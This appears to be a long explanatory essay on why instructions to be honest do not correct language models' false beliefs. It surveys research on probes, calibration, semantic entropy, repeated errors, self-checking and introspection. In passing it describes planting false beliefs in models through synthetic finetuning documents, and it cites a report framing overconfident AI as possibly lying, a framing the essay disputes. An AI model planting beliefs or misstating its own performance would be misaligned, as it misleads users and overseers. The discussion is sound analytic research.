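One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong answer. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

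Using this information is harder than detecting it. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

Larger models have a similar problem with recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

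GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall a quarter to a third of them without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not directly know. The test for knowing is strict, since a model fails if it gets one of the four questions wrong. Even so, many factual errors that look like gaps in a model's knowledge are apparently failures to retrieve stored facts.

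These errors are exceptions to the two-step argument, because the right information survived the first step but didn't reach the answer. They still aren't lies. Both research teams compare them to having a name on the tip of one's tongue, and telling someone in that state to be honest doesn't help them remember the name. Calderon and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped models recall such facts, and they suggest that the right prompt or context can too.

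### How much of the hidden knowledge is hidden

A probe can outperform a model's answers for the trivial reason that the model always gives the same answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 sets of premises, each with a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It did in exactly half the cases. The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%, while a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

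The researchers then compared the model's output scores for the words "yes" and "no". The score for "yes" was always higher, so the model judged every conclusion valid, but the gap was usually wider for conclusions that were valid. The gap alone distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Raising the threshold for "yes" by a fixed amount, which the researchers chose using other logical structures, increased accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

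In the same family's 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008. Most of the apparently hidden knowledge was available from the output scores alone. Villuri and colleagues also tried a task in which an ant follows a list of moves on a grid. When the paths were too long for the model to track, the probe (0.58) and the output scores (0.54) were both close to chance. In such a case, the model has no right answer that a better prompt could bring out.

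Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with the model's output scores, so a badly placed threshold alone does not explain their result. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) also gives evidence of a difference between factual questions and reasoning. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than another model's activations did, but they had no such advantage in mathematical reasoning.

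None of this work is about popular misconceptions. A model that fails to name a record label has probably seen the right answer a few times and nothing that contradicts it. With a misconception, the wrong answer is common in the training text, so the model may well represent it as true. The planted beliefs are consistent with this, since ordinary probes classed most of them as true. The possibility of hidden knowledge is a good reason to try several prompts and allow time for reasoning before calling an error a belief. But there is little evidence yet that models have the truth about common myths stored and ready to use.

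### Admitting doubt

One could object that honesty requires more than not lying, since stating a guess as a fact also misleads. If an instruction to be honest makes a model admit its doubts, the instruction could prevent false statements without changing what the model believes.

How much it helps to tell a model to admit uncertainty depends on whether the model is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a model that never lies has false beliefs about 100 of the same 1,000 questions, and must now say "I'm not sure" whenever its confidence is below 75%. If this applies to 10% of the questions it would have answered correctly, it gives 810 right answers instead of 900. The number of wrong answers could fall by a lot or barely change.

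| Wrong answers with confidence below 75% | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 810 | 40 | 4.7% |
| 10% | 810 | 90 | 10.0% |
| None | 810 | 100 | 11.0% |

If most wrong answers come with low confidence, the rule more than halves the error rate among the answers the model still gives. If confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, the model withholds both at the same rate, and the error rate doesn't change. If all wrong answers come with high confidence, the rule removes only right answers, and the error rate rises slightly.

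Guesses about a stranger's birthday belong in the first row, and a myth that nearly all the training texts repeat belongs in the last. Cases like the Great Wall example, where the model gives the myth a probability of 80%, fall between them. If the model reported that figure honestly, the user would know there was some doubt, but the figure would still favor the wrong answer.

### Pictures that contradict a memorised fact

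Pictures can directly test whether an instruction makes a model set aside what it has memorised, because the picture itself can contradict the memorised answer. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed a detail in pictures of familiar subjects, for example by adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked models that accept both images and text neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They also altered flags, chess positions and game boards, and used optical illusions and grids with one odd cell.

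The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the main test, their average accuracy was 17.05%. Of all their answers, 75.7% matched the one the researchers had predicted from the familiar version or, in the grids, from the surrounding cells. On animals with an extra leg, the models were right 2.1% of the time, and 94.1% of their wrong answers gave the normal number of legs.

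Two instructions made little difference. Telling the models to answer only from what was visible, without assuming anything from prior knowledge, raised average accuracy by 1.87 percentage points. Asking them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.70. Repeating the questions did not expose the errors either. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times, the models gave their most common answer to a question 93% of the time on average. Their average stated confidence was 91%, although they were right only 18% of the time. An instruction to admit doubt would therefore have caught very few of these errors.

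Stronger hints had mixed effects. For the animal pictures, the researchers showed the models two labelled examples, one of them a five-legged animal, said that the labels had been verified, and added that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. The share of o4-mini's answers giving the memorised, normal number fell from 97.3% to 13.0%, but most of its other answers were also wrong. A user with an ordinary question couldn't write such a hint, because they wouldn't know beforehand that the usual answer is wrong.

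Newer models do better, but not reliably. Vo and colleagues found that GPT-5 averaged 30.7% accuracy, with 84.7% on chess pieces and 4.8% on animals. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off. The models chose from four possible counts for each picture in 554 pairs, one normal and one altered, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, compared with 98.9% and 97.5% for people.

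In about 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count, so most errors were not random miscounts. The models were especially likely to do this when something was missing, such as one leg of a four-legged animal. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, fewer than the best open models. High accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model has counted anything.

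Alzahrani and colleagues also warned the models that some images were altered and told them to "count only what you actually see". This raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Switching on reasoning in four of the models raised their accuracy by 3.8 points on average. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the animal harder to recognise, helped about as much as the warning.

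The information needed for a correct answer was often inside the model. Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the output of the image-processing part of one small model, LLaVA-OneVision, and the probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95% accuracy. The complete model answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. In CounterCount, models' attention to the relevant parts of the picture was lower when they answered wrongly, and artificially increasing it raised accuracy by 3.3 points.

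Unlike a misconception, the memorised belief that dogs have four legs is true in general and false only of the dog in the picture. The training text was accurate, but the model relied on it too heavily when it counted the legs. The experiments are still relevant to the argument because the models were instructed to do exactly what an honest observer would do, and they mostly kept reporting what they had memorised.

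### Written rules of honesty

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also write principles of conduct and train their models to follow them. This training changes the model's parameters, so it could in principle have a broader effect than a line in a system prompt. But a document about honesty contains no information about the Great Wall, and a model that has learned to value honesty still has to rely on what it learned about the wall from other texts.

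The effect of an instruction not to lie depends on its wording. The narrowest version forbids the model from saying what it believes to be false, so a model that believes the Great Wall myth can repeat it without breaking the rule. A rule requiring the model to express its actual confidence would make it say "probably" if it gave the myth a probability of 80%, and "certainly" if it gave it 99%. If the rule is to say only what is true, the model breaks it by repeating the myth but has no way of telling that it has done so.

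A rule can also require an action, such as looking up a medical claim before repeating it or showing the calculation behind a number. Following such a rule brings in information that the model did not have or had not used. Vo and colleagues' results include a small example from Molmo, an open model that can mark each object's position before counting. When asked "How many legs does this animal have?" or a similar question, the two versions of Molmo marked positions 39% of the time and averaged 29% accuracy. When told to count the legs, they marked positions 63% of the time and averaged 45% accuracy. The instruction worked for Molmo because it triggered a procedure that examined the picture. The same change of wording raised the five commercial models' accuracy by only 1.2 points.

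### Looking up the answer

In retrieval, a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the text the model receives, so the model can answer from them rather than from what it learned in training. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search and read web pages, had the best results on TruthfulQA among the newer models that Lin and colleagues discuss in an appendix. It still scored well below a person with internet access, particularly on answers that were both truthful and informative.

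The benefit of retrieval depends on what the search returns. In the planted-belief experiments, a detailed false account moved the original model about as far as a detailed true account moved the finetuned one. Reading more pages can make errors more likely. If 80% of the pages on a subject repeat a myth, a model that believes one random page will be wrong 80% of the time, while a model that goes with the majority of five random pages will be wrong 94% of the time. Retrieval works better if it favours sources whose errors differ from those in the training text, such as the specialist-maintained database that the NYU team used to check medical statements.

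A model also has to use the tools that could correct it, and one that is confident in a false answer may not. Vo and colleagues tested o4-mini with and without tools for cropping and enlarging pictures, and its average accuracy was 25.1% with them and 23.2% without. It used the tools on only about 30% of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions was 51.6%, although the gap may partly reflect which questions it used them on. For animals, accuracy was only 8.3% even when it used the tools. A service can search or measure by default instead of leaving the choice to the model, but this does not guarantee that the model's answer will reflect the results.

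### Calculation and formal proof

A model can expose some false beliefs by calculating from other things it has right. One example is the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The human eye can separate two points about a sixtieth of a degree apart. From the Moon, about 384,000 kilometres away, that angle covers roughly 110 kilometres on the Earth's surface. A long line can be visible when it is thinner than that, but a wall five metres wide is 20,000 times thinner and cannot be seen. A model that has these figures right can calculate that the myth is false, even if every text about the wall repeats it.

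But the model has to start the calculation and then use the result instead of the answer it learned in training. The finetuned models rarely changed their answers while reasoning, and the changes were not always towards the truth. Calculation also needs correct inputs. A model that had learned that the wall was 200 kilometres wide would calculate correctly and conclude that the wall was visible. Some facts, such as the result of the Kansas vote, cannot be calculated.

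Formal checking has the same limit. A proof checker is a program that verifies that each step of an argument follows from the ones before it. It guards very well against faulty reasoning, but it does not test the assumptions. Given the premises that everything over 1,000 kilometres long is visible from the Moon and that the Great Wall is over 1,000 kilometres long, it will correctly certify that the wall's visibility follows. This is seldom a problem in pure mathematics, where the assumptions are usually agreed axioms and definitions, but in medicine or history the false belief is often one of the assumptions.

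### Correcting the training text

Changing the training text directly affects the first step. In the earlier calculation, 80 of 100 texts repeated the Great Wall myth, so the model gave the truth a probability of 20%. To raise that to 95%, a developer could delete 79 of the 80 false texts or add 1,500 true ones. Deleting takes far fewer changes, but someone has to identify the false texts, and many of them may be worth keeping for other reasons.

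Adding notices to the false texts is less promising, since the finetuned models learned most of the planted claims even from documents labeled as false. Writing new documents that assume the truth should work better. Synthetic document finetuning can plant a false claim with a few thousand documents, and a developer could use it to replace a misconception. This method corrects one known error at a time, and a developer who is mistaken about which claim is true would plant the false one just as effectively.

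Filtering the training data for reliable sources is cruder but does not require a list of errors. DeepMind selected more heavily for high-quality scientific sources when it trained Gopher, and Gopher did better on TruthfulQA than the original GPT-3. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much the filtering contributed.

Developers can also train a model to rely on the evidence in front of it instead of what it has memorized. Vo and colleagues tested three open models trained to point at objects: two versions of Molmo, and Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters. They averaged 36% accuracy on the altered pictures, about twice the average of the five better-known models in the main test. Moondream counted the legs of altered animals correctly 74% of the time, while none of those five reached 10%. But it got only 2% of the game boards right and none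 of the patterned grids, so this training does not necessarily carry over from one kind of picture to another.

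## Whether a model can report its own mistaken beliefs

An instruction to be honest doesn't correct a model's false beliefs, and asking the model to point them out runs into a logical problem that affects people as much as language models. The problem arises whether a user asks, "Which of your beliefs are false?" or, after an answer about the Great Wall, "Is that belief true?"

### Why nobody can list their own current mistakes

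The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people usually find out what they believe by thinking about the world, not by looking into their minds. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, discusses his example of being asked whether you expect a third world war. To answer, you consider the same facts about armies and governments as you would if asked whether one is coming. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief because you look through the belief to what it is about.

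Another philosopher, Alex Byrne, turned the observation into a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. A person who tries to follow the rule usually describes their own belief correctly, even if the belief is false. Suppose a woman sees water from a neighbour's hose running down her window and concludes that it is raining. She can correctly report that she believes it is raining, but if you ask whether that belief is true, she considers the same wet window and wrongly says yes.

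A model that has learned the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon can correctly report that it treats the claim as true. When a user asks whether the claim is true, the model answers with the same parameters, shaped by the same texts, and the question gives it no new evidence.

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed how odd it would be for him to say that he went to the pictures last Tuesday but does not believe that he did. The sentence could be true. *Epistemic Paradoxes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that other people could say it about Moore, and that he could say it himself in the past tense. The entry calls such a truth a "blindspot" for the person concerned. For example, polar bears have black skin, but someone who thinks they don't can never rationally believe "Polar bears have black skin, but I believe they do not". If a friend's evidence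 convinces him that they do, he no longer holds the false belief, so the second half of the sentence is no longer true.

A rational person who sees evidence of a particular mistake corrects it, and can then report only that they used to be wrong. A model can list popular misconceptions, but if the list reflects what the model treats as true, it will contain only claims the model already rejects.

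Gertler objects that Byrne's rule does not explain how we know what we *already* believe, because following it can create a new belief. Someone with no view about the weather may look out of the window when asked and form one. She compares this to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. The objection matters for questioning models, since a model may also form a judgement only when asked. But false beliefs are no easier to report as a result, because that judgement still depends on what the model learned, unless it consults something new.

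### What the author of a book can know

People can know that they have made mistakes without knowing which ones. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) describes a writer who believes every statement in his new book. Readers have found errors in his earlier books, so he also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. His beliefs cannot all be true, yet he seems reasonable. Makinson took the idea from a 1952 mathematics textbook. Its author, Raymond Wilder, acknowledged in the preface that it contained errors, and the 1982 reprint included three pages of corrections.

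Philosophers disagree about what the example shows. Makinson suggests that each of the writer's beliefs is rational but the whole collection is not. Others think it can be rational to hold beliefs that cannot all be true. The example is less puzzling in terms of probability. If the writer is 99% sure of each of 500 statements, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 500 are right is less than 1%. He should expect about five errors while remaining confident in each statement.

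The preface avoids Moore's problem because it does not identify a particular error. A model can likewise report that some of its answers are wrong, or even that about 5% of its answers on medieval history are wrong. Published test results might provide this information, much as readers did for the writer, but it does not show which statements to correct.

### What would defeat the argument

The argument assumes that speakers can consult only the evidence that misled them, but people can often find other reasons to doubt a belief. A man who is sure that a restaurant opens on Mondays might remember that he heard this from a friend who is often wrong, or notice that his memory is hazy. Either would give him a reason to check, even though neither is a fact about the restaurant.

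To report its own mistaken beliefs, a model would need some signal in its activations or behaviour that tends to differ between false beliefs and true ones, and it would have to use that signal when it reports on itself. Confidence can serve as the signal if the model is less confident when it is wrong. If the model is as confident in a myth as in the truth, it would need a different signal.

### Measuring disagreement between answers

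One possible sign of an error is disagreement between a model's answers to the same question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known way to measure this disagreement.

They sample ten answers from the model, then group the ones that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The semantic entropy is then

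SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

where *P*(*c*) is the probability of a group of answers *c*, and the sum covers all the groups. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group as its probability. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is about 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30.

Semantic entropy works well on answers that vary arbitrarily. When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model sometimes named the right variant of the protein KRAS and sometimes a different one. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that arbitrary errors like this were a major category in the models they tested.

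"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" excludes consistent errors that models learn from common misconceptions in their training data. Its co-author Sebastian Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The method misses them because entropy doesn't depend on which answer is true. If a model gives the Great Wall myth a probability of 80% and the truth 20%, the entropy is 0.50, and it stays 0.50 if those probabilities are reversed.

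### Errors that a model repeats every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Hexiang Tan and colleagues measured how common repeated errors are and how well different methods detect them. They recorded each model's answer at temperature 0, then sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5 for every wrong answer. If all 16 answers meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent; otherwise, they called it inconsistent.

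This definition is strict. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that gives the Great Wall myth a probability of 80% will repeat it about 94% of the time, so the chance that all 15 samples repeat it is only about 40%. If the model gives the myth a probability of 90%, that chance rises to 83%. Many systematic errors would therefore count as inconsistent.

The researchers tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Asking the same question repeatedly therefore exposed a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

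Tan and colleagues compared detection methods on two test sets, one in which all the errors were self-consistent and another in which all were inconsistent. The two sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and both subjects.

| Detector | What it measures | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
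|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own judgement | Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings across ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other subject | The model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
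| Probe trained on the same subject | The model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Among the methods that needed no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but it was useless on self-consistent ones. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the researchers selected self-consistent errors for having samples that agreed. The entropy of these errors is therefore close to zero, while some correct answers vary and look more suspect.

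The other results are better evidence of whether models contain a trace of their own unreliability, because the definition does not force those detectors to fail. The model's own judgement averaged about 0.66 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.79 on the others. That is better than guessing, so the argument from transparency does not hold perfectly. The probes' scores fell by a similar amount but from a higher starting point, so the activations contain some information that the model's judgement leaves out.

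A detector with an AUROC of 0.66 is not much help in practice. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and someone looking for the errors is willing to recheck 90 of the right answers too. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would catch about 70 of the wrong answers, one with 0.75 would catch 37, and one with 0.66 would catch 24 and let the other 76 pass as true.

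Adding a second model's activations raised the average score of the probes trained on the other subject from 0.75 to 0.83, partly because different models often make different self-consistent errors. In one comparison on science questions, the activations of a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters were almost as informative about Qwen2.5 7B's errors (0.81) as Qwen's own activations were (0.83), so Qwen's activations held little special information about where it was wrong.

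Tan and colleagues did not establish what causes self-consistent errors, but they suggest misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training. A model may also repeat the same guess about a fact it never learned, so these errors may not all be honest errors from biased text. The detection scores might differ if they all were.

More recent work also finds many repeated errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked three small models questions about financial reports and sampled eight answers to each. On one set of questions, Qwen3-8B was the most accurate, with 69.9% right, but 19% of all its answers were unanimous and wrong, which was nearly two thirds of its errors. Llama-3.1-8B got only 60.1% right, but 5% of its answers were unanimous and wrong, or about one in eight of its errors. A user who looked for disagreement among repeated answers would therefore have caught far more of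 Llama's mistakes than Qwen's.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers that a model gave with a probability of at least 95%. Agreement between samples barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. How widely the remaining probability was spread over other tokens separated them better, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732. A model's token probabilities can therefore contain a sign, though a fairly weak one, that a very confident answer is wrong.

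### Reasoning makes wrong answers agree more

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested whether reasoning before answering exposes a model's own errors. It compared repeated answers from two Qwen3 models (8 billion and 32 billion parameters) with reasoning switched on and off. Each model kept the same parameters in both settings, so nothing else about it could explain the difference in its answers.

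Each model answered every question eight times. Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to a question would match. For example, if three wrong answers were "12" and two were "15", the chance would be 0.4. Reasoning raised the average chance of a match in all ten comparisons, which covered mathematics, science and general knowledge. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on difficult science questions. The pattern remained when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

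Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The share of problems they answered correctly less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%, so users are better off with reasoning overall. But when a reasoning model makes a mistake, asking the same question again is less likely to reveal the mistake.

Althoubi also found that, in the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but an incorrect one with reasoning on. A model that had learned to flag its low-probability answers as doubtful with reasoning off would therefore be more likely to flag a correct answer than an incorrect one with reasoning on.

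### Models that check their own answers

There is also good evidence that models can recognise some of their mistakes. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues argued that language models mostly know what they know. In one of their methods, a model writes several answers, reads them, and gives the probability that one of them is true. In another, a model is trained to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. Farquhar and colleagues later found that the first method had an average AUROC of 0.698 across their tests and seemed to improve with model size. Semantic entropy did better still, so they concluded that models are even better at recognising what they don't know than Kadavath's team had argued.

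In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) put about 7,200 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which got 75.5% right. They then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether it was correct. The model judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

Of every 1,000 answers, about 755 were right and 245 wrong. The model rejected about 15 of the right answers and 78 of the wrong ones, so about 84% of its rejections were correct. Withholding the rejected answers would lower the error rate among the answers given from 24.5% to 18.4%. Self-checking therefore helps, but the model still accepted about 167 of the wrong answers.

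The check can work because judging a finished answer is a different task from producing one. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition, as when someone says a name and then realises it is wrong. They found a signal consistent with this in the model's activations at the line break right after the answer, before the model had read any request to check. Among wrong answers, a probe of these activations predicted which ones the model would later reject, with an AUROC of 0.96. The probability the model had assigned to the answer predicted this no better than chance (0.48).

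That probe predicted the model's verdict on an answer, not whether the answer was true. A model can recognise an error only if what it knows conflicts with the answer it just gave. When Gemma rejected a wrong answer, it gave a different one on its second attempt 97% of the time, although the new answer was usually wrong too. Moore's paradox would lead us to expect this, since the model abandoned the claim instead of continuing to believe it while calling it false. The answers it rejected were probably never stable beliefs.

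Self-checks should catch slips and failures of recall, and they may catch guesses such as an invented birthday. They should do worst on false claims that nearly all the training texts support, because the model will rate those claims as correct. Kumaran and colleagues tested trivia and a language-understanding task, not common misconceptions, so their results don't measure how much worse self-checks do on them.

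The model was better at spotting plausible wrong answers supplied by the researchers than at spotting its own wrong answers. On a standard measure of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, it scored 2.57 for supplied answers and 1.67 for its own. The two kinds of wrong answer may differ in difficulty, but part of the gap probably arises because a model tends to judge its own mistakes correct.

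### A good average and a particular mistake

A model's stated confidence can match its overall accuracy without showing which of its answers are wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that search for information before answering. In the simpler version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 102 of them (82.9%) were right.

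The company running the service could correct this overconfidence by replacing every confidence figure with 83%. The model would then be almost perfectly calibrated on these answers, and users would know to expect about 21 mistakes. But all 123 answers would have the same figure, so the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. Like Makinson's author, the model could report that some of its answers were wrong but not which ones to check. Claude Fable 5 was closer to calibrated and gave a wider range of confidence figures, so low confidence could at least mark the doubtful answers.

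Average confidence is still useful. If a hospital knows that a tenth of a model's answers about drug doses are wrong, it can check every answer or decide not to use the model for drug doses. But it can't save work by checking only the wrong answers, because the average doesn't show which ones they are.

The Brier score, a common measure of stated confidence, combines accuracy, calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. A model that is right 95% of the time and always says "95%" gets an excellent score of about 0.05, although it can't identify any of its mistakes.

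In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), larger models of the same generation consistently had better (lower) Brier scores. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort and about 0.12 with standard or high effort. Newer models were not always better. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103. These are real differences in how far a user can rely on a model's stated confidence, but part of the improvement may come from being right more often.

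*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that a current model can rank its own chances of success. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and give each a probability of success. They removed 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its probabilities separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.714, even though it had already left out the problems it considered too hard. This ability may not extend to recognizing false beliefs, because a problem can look difficult before anyone tries to solve it, but a false belief about the Great Wall need not look different from a true one.

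Some older models could not even estimate their overall performance accurately. Axios' *AI is overconfident even when wrong, says report* describes a study in which Gemini played a Pictionary-like drawing game. Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 of 20 sketches right, got fewer than one, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14. The article presents such results as a sign that AI may be lying, but they don't show that Gemini knew its real score, and they are equally consistent with an honest but badly mistaken estimate.

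Training a model to state how consistent its answers are would not solve the problem either, because a model that learned to do this perfectly would state 100% confidence in any wrong answer it always gives. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried a version of this training on the small model Gemma 3 4B.

### Whether models can examine their own states

A model might do better if it could inspect its internal states directly. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to some of their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that you can tell you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while others have to infer it from what you say and do. The same paper describes a model that appeared to have such access to the temperature at which its text was sampled, but it was inferring the temperature from the style of what it had written, which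 any reader could do.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a stricter test. He added a pattern of activations representing a concept to the model's own activations, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected "thought". Some Claude models reported the injection on a fair share of trials, though they could not have inferred it from the visible text, and they rarely reported one when nothing had been added. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports the finding with a similar task and identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports a change and where it locates the change.

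Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass Lindsey's test by noticing that something was unusual, without representing its own states. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When offered "manipulated prompt" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude version that Lindsey used, so their results weaken his interpretation without refuting it.

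Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models received false evidence, for instance that the capital of France is Rome, and had to predict how strongly their activations favoured the stored fact or the false claim. The models had some success, which looked like insight into their own beliefs. But simple classifiers that saw only the representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well or better without access to the conflict inside the model. The researchers suspect that the names alone indicate how well known a fact is, and so how firmly a model is likely to hold it.

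Other studies give more support to the idea that models can report on themselves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models could sometimes describe a hidden rule of behaviour they had learned from examples, and work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed.

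Even a model with perfect access to its own beliefs would not know from that alone which ones are false. If it wrongly believed that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, it would accurately report that belief. To find the mistake by introspection, it would need other information, such as a record that it learned the claim mainly from forum posts. When researchers planted beliefs in models, an adversarial probe could find traces of them, but the models rarely rejected the planted claims when told to scrutinise what they knew.

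## How often different models make the same mistake, and why

A second model can catch mistakes that the first cannot find in its own answers, but only if it does not make the same mistakes. Published figures for how often models share mistakes range from under 10% to 87%, largely because researchers counted different things.

### Three measures of shared error

Suppose three models answer ten questions, each with four options. A tick marks a right answer, and a letter shows which wrong option the model chose.

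| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | B | C | D | B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model Y | C | D | B | C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model Z | B | C | ✓ | ✓ | D | B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

All three models get six questions right, but how alike they seem depends on the measure.

| Pair | Questions both got wrong | Error correlation | Same wrong answer when both err | Agreement adjusted for accuracy |
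|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 4 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.32 |
| X and Z | 2 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Y and Z | 2 | 0.17 | 0% | −0.02 |

The simplest measure is how often two models err on the same questions. Each of these models is wrong 40% of the time, so with independent errors a pair would both be wrong on 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the questions. The error correlation, *ρ*, measures the excess over that figure. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relation for two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

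share both get wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For X and Z, this is 0.16 + 0.167 × 0.24, or 20%. Gorbett and colleagues apply the formula to true-or-false claims, where two models that both err must give the same answer. When a question has more than two options, they can choose different wrong answers. For example, X and Y err on exactly the same questions but never choose the same wrong option.

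Another measure therefore considers only the questions both models got wrong, and gives the share on which they chose the same wrong option. Models that picked at random among the wrong options would match a third of the time with four options and a ninth of the time with ten.

Agreement adjusted for accuracy covers all the questions, including those that both models got right:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

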